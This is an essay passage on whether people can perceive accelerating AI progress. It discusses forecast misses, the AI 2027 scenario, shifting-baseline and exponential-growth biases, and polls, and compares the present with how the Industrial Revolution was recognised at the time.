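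Measuring surprise in bits also doesn't show whether progress was faster or slower than forecast. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. These results were surprising because progress was slower than expected. To learn about speed, an observer therefore also has to know the direction of each miss. On all four AI questions, progress was faster than forecast.

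Across all subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. That result is consistent with most things changing smoothly, but the choice of questions also helped the rule, because many were about slow-moving quantities and others were about unlikely events that did not happen.

### How many years early?

A more familiar measure is the gap between the date people expected and the date of the event. It shows whether a forecast was too early or too late, and most people find years easier to think about than bits. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd used it to score 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. In his account,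 only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most others on the forecasting panel expected less. The best score reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early. Most forecasters also thought that by the end of 2026 AI would reach a three-hour time horizon on a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time, and it did so in April.

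The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years early, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which makes it a surprise of 3.8 bits. Altman did better, writing in his essay that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights".

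A miss of 28 years is about nine times as large as a miss of three, but the researchers were also looking much further ahead. Dividing the expected wait by the actual wait adjusts for that difference. The researchers expected to wait about 29 years and waited 21 months, so the event came about 17 times as fast as they expected. For Todd's forecast of a near-perfect FrontierMath score, the ratio is four or five.

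Counting how many years early events arrive can bias the result in a way that measuring in bits avoids. An event expected in 2054 can enter the record before then only if it comes early. A list made in 2026 of the long-range forecasts that have already come true will therefore include only forecasts that were too slow, even if the forecasters were right on average. Questions with a fixed closing date, like those in the tournament, avoid this problem because they are scored whether or not the event happens.

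Some of Todd's examples do have fixed dates, and in these too, progress was faster than forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd's list leans towards mathematics, programming and money, where AI moved fastest. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Someone who knew only these forecasts would conclude that the period had gone roughly as expected.

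### AI 2027 as a yardstick

Most forecasts give one number for one date. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes the state of AI at many dates as AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Readers can therefore compare real progress with the scenario's by finding the point in the scenario that the world has reached, then dividing the time that passed in the scenario by the time that passed in reality.

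In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantifiable measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario takes about eighteen months. Todd reports that the figure was 70 to 90% by October. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, a scorecard of 53 predictions after one year, listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. The other 22 were only starting to show or could not be tested yet.

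AI progress was slower than *AI 2027* described and faster than nearly everyone else predicted. The lag need not have surprised the scenario's writers, who thought it quite likely that reality would fall behind the story. *AI 2027* described what they considered the single most likely course of events, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave events an even chance of happening, were later.

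The 65% also combines measures with very different results. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The lowest score was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of its developers. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this score mostly reflected a correction to the starting point. After publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project learned of a METR study which suggested that AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than the project had assumed. It thinks the scenario's grade is arguably too harsh for this reason.

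This is a weakness in the yardstick because its makers care most about uplift. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives uplift more weight than revenue or time horizon in predicting full automation of coding, though it acknowledges that time horizon is easier to measure. A pace of 65% or 90% therefore depends partly on what the graders currently believe about uplift, which nobody has measured well.

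### Forecasts that came late or not at all

Some past forecasts were too bold, though the events of 2026 make them easy to forget. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. AI made people in such jobs more productive without eliminating the jobs.

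Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought early in 2025 that there were good arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. That did not happen, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that one company's AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. *How did Leopold do* calls this the clearest miss in a generally good record. No AI developer had reached that figure by September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. AI revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner forecast, but much faster than the superforecasters did.

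### When fast change surprises nobody

Surprise depends on the forecaster as well as on the world. An event that everyone thought certain carries zero bits of surprise, however much it changes, so a singularity that people had predicted correctly would surprise nobody. Total solar eclipses, for example, darken the sky in the middle of the day even though astronomers predict them to the second.

AI can progress very rapidly and hardly surprise forecasters, as scores on the FrontierMath test show. Another group of forecasters predicted how AI would do on several tests in 2025. When they began, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, or 24% once OpenAI had announced its o3 model. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Yet most of Todd's panel, writing in August 2025, did not expect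 even 32% until after the end of 2026, so the result came at least a year earlier than they expected.

How accurate past forecasts look can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of people. Several years before ChatGPT, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers six years later and found that, taken together, they had got the pace "just right". The blog Planned Obsolescence looked at forecasts about language models in particular and found that the progress of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

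Overconfident forecasts also cause surprise. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was how AI would rank against human contestants in a programming competition. The ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could contain the right answer, whatever it turned out to be (Carlini, 2025). Many of these people will be surprised in 2027 even if AI progresses at an ordinary pace.

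The same result can surprise some specialists and not others. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated in April 2026 that AI tools were making engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast, but that AI progress as a whole had sped up by only 1.15 or 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the research, and experiments also need computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the speed-up Greenblatt expected for 2026 as between 1.15 and 1.3.

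METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's pace had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The top of Greenblatt's range barely reached the bottom of METR's. The two estimates cover slightly different things, since METR studied one company and did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. Still, the finding surprised METR's own staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that, taken naively, it implied faster future progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team.

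Mowshowitz was not surprised, and found it odd that others were. He pointed out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. He may have judged better, but his lack of surprise is harder to check than Greenblatt's miss, because Greenblatt wrote down a number, and Fischhoff and Beyth's students also reported feeling that they had known all along.

Greenblatt had now forecast progress that was too fast for 2025 and too slow for 2026. Good forecasters revise their views, which changes what their surprise can measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes one such revision. Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but after seeing how well AI handled large programming jobs, he expected it to be a good deal faster. According to the *AI 2027 Tracker*, Kokotajlo moved his median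 date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later events will surprise both of them less than they would have before these revisions.

In a simple example, a quantity starts at 1, doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. At the end of the first year, one forecaster assumes that it will keep doubling every year and never revises this. Another assumes each year that the latest growth rate will continue.

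| Year | Growth in the year | Actual level | Forecast never revised | Actual level as a multiple of it | Forecast revised yearly | Actual level as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 times | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 times | 24 | 8 | 3 | 18 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 5 times | 120 | 16 | 7.5 | 96 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6 times | 720 | 32 | 22.5 | 600 | 1.2 |

Growth gets faster every year, but the second forecaster's errors get smaller. If Vinge was right that a singularity can be recognised by the failure of forecasting, this quantity looks less like a singularity each year. If growth had instead stayed at threefold after year 2, the second forecaster would have been exactly right from year 3 on, even though the quantity kept tripling.

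The first forecaster's prediction would be poor advice, but it is useful for measuring change because it stays fixed while the world changes. The second forecaster keeps revising upwards and still comes out too low every time. This pattern probably means that the thing being forecast is accelerating, which a single year's miss could not show.

The forecasters are also changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now do about as well on a forecasting test as superforecasters, the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 under time pressure, while the AI systems answered different questions later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.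 If AI does become the better forecaster, people who rely on it may be surprised less often even as change speeds up.

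## Why does rapid change come to feel ordinary?

In a 2025 essay, Altman suggests why the last few years have felt so calm. People were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, but soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. They went from admiring its medical diagnoses to asking when it would develop the cures. Altman writes, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum that anyone expects. He also predicts that expectations and capabilities will rise equally quickly. If so, people living through a singularity would feel about as impressed at each stage as at the one before, so their feelings would not help them recognise it.

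Altman also writes in the essay that "most of us are pretty used to it". thezvi replied that this is clearly false of the world's population, or America's, and probably false even of Altman's readers. He thinks people pick up a few easy benefits, take them for granted and get on with their day without finding out what else the systems can do. He writes about AI constantly, but even he had not found time to work out everything OpenAI's o3 model could do. He also attributes the shortage of AI scams and of large jumps in productivity to people not knowing what is possible.

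Surveys support thezvi's point about who "us" refers to. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in April 2025, two months before Altman's essay, 51% of US adults said they never used AI for personal activities, and only 14% used it daily. By November, 38% never used it and 21% used it daily. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts daily chatbot users at roughly one in four. People who have never seen AI's abilities can't have got used to them, even if they are used to hearing about the technology.

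A demonstration of the best current AI system should startle people if they have mostly ignored AI, but not if they have got used to it. If they have ignored it, their calm could end when they or their employers start using the systems that already exist. Both explanations could be partly right, since thezvi grants that people get used to weird things "remarkably quickly".

### Baselines that move

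Much of the research on getting used to change comes from the study of nature. In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and it takes the smaller stocks as normal. As a result, each generation sees only a modest part of the total decline.

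Pauly acknowledged in his title that his evidence was anecdotal. A colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets. A decade after the essay, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named five times as many once-abundant but now depleted species as young fishers did.

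In Pauly's account, the baseline moves because older people retire. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* that it can also move within a few years. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that mentioned the weather in each county each week. Because some places and seasons had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, they could compare how much people said about a temperature where it was new and where it had become common.

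People commented more on the weather when temperatures were unusual, but this faded when the same temperatures recurred year after year. Weeks 3°C colder than the 1980s average drew no extra comment in places that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. People judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Unusual heat stopped attracting comment even sooner, though that estimate was less precise.

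People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats or air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. Altman expects people both to get used to AI and to adapt to it, but in the weather data, people got used to extreme temperatures enough to stop remarking on them without adapting to them.

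A baseline that follows a few years behind the present hides how far a steady trend has gone. Moore and colleagues applied such a baseline to a high-emissions climate projection. The projected warming was very large by 2100 when measured from the late twentieth century, but stayed only slightly above zero all century when measured from the moving baseline. About a quarter of years would have seemed cooler than expected.

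A change of pace remains visible against a moving baseline, at least at first. Suppose people judge change by the ratio of a technology's present level to its level three years earlier. In the table, one quantity doubles every year, and the other doubles every year until year 6 and then quadruples every year.

| Year | Steady doubling: level | Compared with three years earlier | Speed-up after year 6: level | Compared with three years earlier |
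|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 times | 8 | 8 times |
| 6 | 64 | 8 times | 64 | 8 times |
| 7 | 128 | 8 times | 256 | 16 times |
| 8 | 256 | 8 times | 1,024 | 32 times |
| 9 | 512 | 8 times | 4,096 | 64 times |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8 times | 262,144 | 64 times |

Suppose people compare the present with three years ago. If a measure of progress doubles every year, its present level is always eight times the level they remember, however large the total rise. If it starts doubling every six months, that ratio climbs for three years, which gives people a chance to notice the change. The ratio then settles at 64, and the faster pace can come to feel normal too.

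The weather study makes it plausible that people judge technology by recent experience and that their baseline moves within years rather than generations. The figure of two to eight years applies to technology only by analogy, because nobody has measured how quickly the baseline moves there. The same temperatures return every winter, so people can get used to them, whereas new AI models bring abilities that nobody has met before. Everyone in a county also has the same weather, but only some of them use AI. Moore and colleagues warn that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Losing a job to AI may be similarly hard to get used to.

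### The lake that stopped freezing

How large a trend seems also depends on how it is shown. In 2025, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, using an invented town where people skated on the lake in winter. They showed each of 799 people one graph covering 1939 to 2019, which gave either the average winter temperature or only whether the lake had frozen each year. They made the graphs in pairs, so that the trend was equally strong in both.

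On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, and people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group even perceived a larger temperature change than the temperature group did. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

A further experiment suggested one reason. The researchers asked another group whether their graph contained a changepoint, defined as a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern. No graph contained a sudden shift, because the chance of freezing fell gradually over the whole period. Yet 73% of those who saw a lake graph reported a changepoint, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. A gradual fall produces mostly frozen winters, then a mixture, then mostly open water, and viewers can easily imagine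 a dividing line somewhere in the mixture. A statistical model for detecting changepoints also tended to identify particular years in the lake data. The wording of the question may have raised both percentages, since a single unusual winter could also count as a pronounced deviation.

People hear about AI progress both as gradual change, such as a capability index rising by a few points, and as milestones that are either reached or not, such as winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. If the lake result applies to technology, people who follow the milestones will perceive larger and more sudden changes than people who follow the index. Their impression of a break would then be weak evidence that one occurred. Milestones can still be the right thing to watch, because some practical consequences depend on whether a threshold has been crossed.

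The comparison with AI remains untested. Participants saw eighty years of data in about two minutes, whereas people experience technological change gradually. Feelings about the lake may also have contributed to the effect. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with plain temperature labels, part of the effect disappeared for weak trends but not for clear ones.

### Straight-line guesses about exponential growth

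People also tend to project exponential growth in too straight a line, an error called *exponential growth bias*. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to continue exponentially growing series of numbers. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct figure, and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

During the first coronavirus lockdown, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked students at Swiss universities to estimate, without a calculator, how many people would be infected after 30 days if a country started with 974 infected people and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about 1 million, but the median answer was 15,000. Adding the first day's increase thirty times gives about 8,600, so the median answer was much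 closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer.

Wagenaar and Timmers give a simple model of how people underestimate exponential growth in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced* (1978). If the true series grows as e^(bx), people continue it roughly as e^(βbx), where β is typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every year, a β of 0.2 means that people expect it to grow about 15% a year. They therefore expect it to double in five years, when it will actually grow 32-fold. Showing people more of the series did not improve their answers.

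People make a similar mistake about growth that has already happened. In a March 2020 study, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

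The size of the bias depends on how the question is asked. When Schonger and Sele told students that infections doubled every three days, instead of giving the equivalent daily percentage, the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000. When the students were asked how long it would take to reach 1 million cases, the median answer was correct. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found in 1977 that shrinking series are also easier to extrapolate. People may therefore grasp the pace of AI progress better from a doubling time, or from a price that keeps halving, than from a growth rate.

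Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the original experiment's design was flawed and that the many scientists who cited it during the pandemic overlooked this. The figure for β is based partly on that experiment, so it deserves some caution. The Swiss and coronavirus studies are separate evidence for the bias itself.

On its own, exponential growth bias should make rapid progress feel surprising. Someone who expects 15% growth each year but sees a doubling should be astonished every time. But the surprise can be brief if people quickly get used to each new model and make their next straight-line guess from there.

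### Does a solved task still count as intelligence?

People can make an achievement seem ordinary by deciding that it never required intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, with computers close to that level, he told *The New York Times* he had realised that chess did not require thought. Writers on AI call this habit the AI effect.

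The Turing test is a more recent example. For decades it was the best-known proposal for recognising machine intelligence. A judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the person in 73% of five-minute conversations. Many commentators replied that the test measured imitation, or how easily people are fooled. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well machines learn new skills. When OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them in December 2024, Chollet called it a breakthrough but not general intelligence, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. A harder set of puzzles followed within months.

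An experiment by the psychologists Santoro and Monin suggests that people redefine what it means to be human in a similar way. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. The experiment concerned human nature rather than intelligence, and recorded only the immediate response to one article. Still, it suggests that people may change their definitions because they have noticed AI's progress. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will eventually get used to these advances and stop feeling the need to change their definitions.

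Changing the definition is sometimes right, because a machine can pass a test without the ability the test was meant to show. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019 language models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

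Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were using accidental patterns in the wording. They collected about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and removed those whose wording most obviously gave away the answer. The best models scored between 59% and 79%, while people scored 94%. Sceptics who had refused to credit the models with common sense were at least partly right. Their objection has since become much weaker, because GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, although some of the answers may have been in its training text.

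When people revise a criterion after a machine meets it, new problems that need the same ability help show whether the revision is fair. If the machine fails them, it never had the ability. If it passes and people still dismiss the task, they have changed the standard. Chess is a different case because nobody doubted that Deep Blue played well. But it could do nothing else, so Hofstadter was right to give up the idea that winning at chess takes general intelligence. People who withdraw every criterion as soon as a machine meets it, however, will never recognise a threshold.

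### What people say about the pace of AI

Polls show that most Americans have not become indifferent to AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in May. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that, of 2,140 US adults polled in September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right.

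AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the technology was advancing too fast. This is evidence against the idea that wonders simply become routine, but "too fast" is partly a judgement about what is desirable. The two groups differed even though they were judging the same technology, and someone who fears for their job may find any pace too fast.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of adults surveyed in March 2026 said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern. Hindsight bias would hide some of the surprise, so the true share who had expected slower progress may be higher than 51%.

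The same poll also has the best support for Altman and thezvi. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Yet Americans' answers about how much AI affected their daily lives hardly changed. In 2026, 21% said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all. People may have adjusted to each new use as they adopted it, as Altman would expect, or they may have used AI only for small things, as thezvi would expect.

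Many people therefore think AI is moving fast even though they feel little effect on their own lives. It is harder to tell whether they have noticed it speeding up, because none of these questions was about how the pace compared with a year earlier.

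## Were earlier transformations recognised at the time?

Kelly argued in his 2006 essay on The Technium that nobody living through a singularity could perceive it, and he called this his most important objection. He wrote that a shift from one level of organisation to the next is "completely imperceptible from WITHIN" and that the discontinuity appears only in retrospect. If he is right, polls about the pace of AI would be little help in recognising a singularity.

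Kelly retells a friend's story about cavemen chatting round a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them announces that they are talking to each other, using words, and another suspects him of drinking. Kelly argues that this scene could never have happened, because language developed too gradually for the people involved to notice.

The story is invented, and the first speakers left no testimony. If language took many generations to develop, no one lived both before and after it. Kelly's claim is therefore a hypothesis, but it can be tested against later transformations that have written records. The answer matters for the present dispute. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself.

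### Why the economists expected growth to stop

The Industrial Revolution in Britain at first seems to support Kelly. The historical demographer E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". Wrigley writes that an ordinary Englishman of the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one at home. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the age, did not see it either, and dismissed the possibility.

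They expected growth to end because production needed land as well as labour and capital, and the supply of land could not keep growing. Almost everything people used came from the land, including food, wool, leather, timber and the charcoal used to smelt iron. Making more cloth required more pasture for sheep, and making more iron required more woodland. As the economy grew, farmers had to cultivate poorer land or work the good land harder, so each extra worker and each extra pound of capital produced less. In their view, better techniques could postpone the end of growth but not prevent it. Ricardo thought "the laws of nature" made the limit permanent.

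The argument was sound for every economy until then. Coal made its main premise false, because coal is energy that plants stored long ago and does not depend on this year's harvest. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, from a VoxEU column, show how the balance changed.

| Decade | Coal, thousand terajoules a year | All other sources, thousand terajoules a year | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
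| 1561–70 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1600–9 | 15 | 64 | 19% |
| 1650–9 | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| 1700–9 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750–9 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800–9 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850–9 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

Coal use per head doubled steadily, roughly every half-century, for three hundred years. On a logarithmic chart, this growth is nearly a straight line, with nothing to mark an industrial revolution. The chart doesn't show the important changes. Until the eighteenth century, coal supplied only heat, and people and animals did most of the mechanical work. Steam engines then turned that heat into motion. Coal also let the economy grow past a limit that someone could have calculated. To make iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century, Britain would have had to cover its entire land surface with trees.

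Smith could hardly have known this, since *The Wealth of Nations* appeared in 1776, the year in which James Watt's first commercial engines started work. Ricardo, who published his *Principles* in 1817, had less excuse. But Wrigley thinks it is more important to explain why the faster growth did not end, as all earlier growth had, than why it began. Nobody in 1800 could observe whether the acceleration would last, and even someone who had measured it correctly would have had good reason to expect it to stop, and to stop sooner the faster it went.

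### Who noticed, and what they noticed

Some people at the time did notice the change, so "imperceptible" is too strong. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, many of them skilled textile workers, smashed machines they blamed for ruining their trades, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. In 1814, three years before Ricardo's book, Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who compiled statistics, wrote that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years was astonishing and almost beyond belief.

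In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle called his period "the Age of Machinery". He wrote that nothing was now done by hand and that machines were displacing artisans everywhere. Carlyle saw a break with the past, but he was not predicting economic growth. He opened the essay by complaining about people who make prophecies, and urged readers to pay attention to what was close at hand.

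The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote in 1837 that an industrial revolution had taken hold of England, and credited it to Watt and to Richard Arkwright, the cotton-spinning pioneer. A French diplomat had used the phrase in a letter as early as 1799. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, in *Condition of the Working Class in England*, traced the revolution to the steam engine and the cotton machines of the previous century, and wrote that its historical importance was "only now beginning to be recognised". By his dating, this was about eighty years after it began. The name became standard only after Arnold Toynbee's Oxford lectures of 1881–82, which covered the period from 1760 and were published in 1884.

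Carlyle and Engels wrote while the factories were still spreading, which counts against Kelly's claim. He could answer that the transition was already over by 1845, so Engels was looking back on it. That defence would make the claim impossible to refute, since anyone's recognising the transition would be taken as proof that it had ended. It also fits the economic record badly, because Wrigley notes that output, real incomes and life expectancy all improved faster in the century and a half after 1850 than in the two centuries before.

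Kelly is closer to the truth about where the change was leading. Engels expected the English workers to revolt, and Wrigley writes that Marx, who recognised the enormous new power to produce, thought most people would gain little or nothing from it. Both recognised a revolution, but neither foresaw more than a century of rising living standards for whole populations. Big Sky Ideas (2012) quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's scornful remark that Malthus and Ricardo "lived at the threshold" of the most spectacular economic development ever witnessed, but Schumpeter was writing in the 1940s and knew what had followed.

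### A starting date that keeps moving

Kelly also claims that the discontinuity becomes visible afterwards. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British growth that showed a clear break in the 1780s. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that these figures gave too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy, and in 1992 they published joint estimates.

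| Period | Growth of British output per year, Deane and Cole | Growth of British output per year, Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Population was growing too, so the rise for each person was smaller. On Deane and Cole's figures, income per head grew by 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830, or more than 60% in total. Crafts put the rate at 0.5% a year, or about 17% in total. A worker who saw no dramatic improvement in that time may have been right.

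The revisions also moved growth back in time. Historians know roughly how rich Britain was in the mid-nineteenth century, so if it grew more slowly on the way there, it must have been richer at the start. Some earlier growth must have made it so. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the beginning in records of English wages and population from 1250 on. Their simplest model is

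log W = constant + log A − α log L,

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the number of workers and α measures how strongly crowding on fixed land pushes wages down. If α were 0.5, a doubling of the population would cut wages by 29%. If wages held steady while the population doubled, productivity must therefore have risen by 41%.

The Black Death makes it possible to estimate how population affected wages, because it killed a large part of the population without making the survivors better at farming. Wages rose as plagues halved the population, then fell again as it recovered. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, which means that productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages were higher than the size of the population would predict. The statistical model dates the start of sustained productivity growth to 1600.

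"When Did Growth Begin?" estimates that English productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, which is about 8% over a forty-year working life. Plague and bad harvests moved wages by far more than that, and nobody at the time was compiling a national series of either wages or population, so people in 1640 had no way of knowing that growth had begun.

Even with such records, the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution is hard to pin down. The starting date of 1600 stayed the same through several drafts of the study, but the figures for the later break changed. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), the slides of Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) and the draft of Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) all gave different figures for that break from those in the published article.

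| Version | Productivity growth per decade from 1600 | Start of the faster phase | Growth per decade in the faster phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 abstract | 4% | 1810 | "rapid acceleration" |
| 2022 slides | 3% | 1760 | 4% |
| 2023 draft | 3% | 1770 | 6% |
| 2025 article, main model | 2% | 1810 | 5% |
| 2025 article, importance of land held constant | 3% | about 1800 | 16% |

The last two rows use the same history. In the main model, steam power made land less important to production, which accounts for much of the faster growth of output. When land's importance is held constant, the same improvement counts as productivity, so the break is more than three times as large. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. The threshold in the productivity curve will look sharp or mild depending on that choice.

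Other researchers give other starting dates. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in income per person from 1270. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues see western Europe pulling away from other regions after about 1500. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Hanson treats growth after the Industrial Revolution as a separate growth mode. Economists agree that this growth was unlike anything in the Middle Ages, but even with hindsight they disagree about when the change began.

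### Electric motors and the missing productivity

Electricity was much easier to notice than a productivity trend. Thomas Edison's lamp dates from 1879, and his central power station in New York opened soon afterwards. Yet in 1900 electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, who used them to explain why a highly visible technology may take decades to raise productivity.

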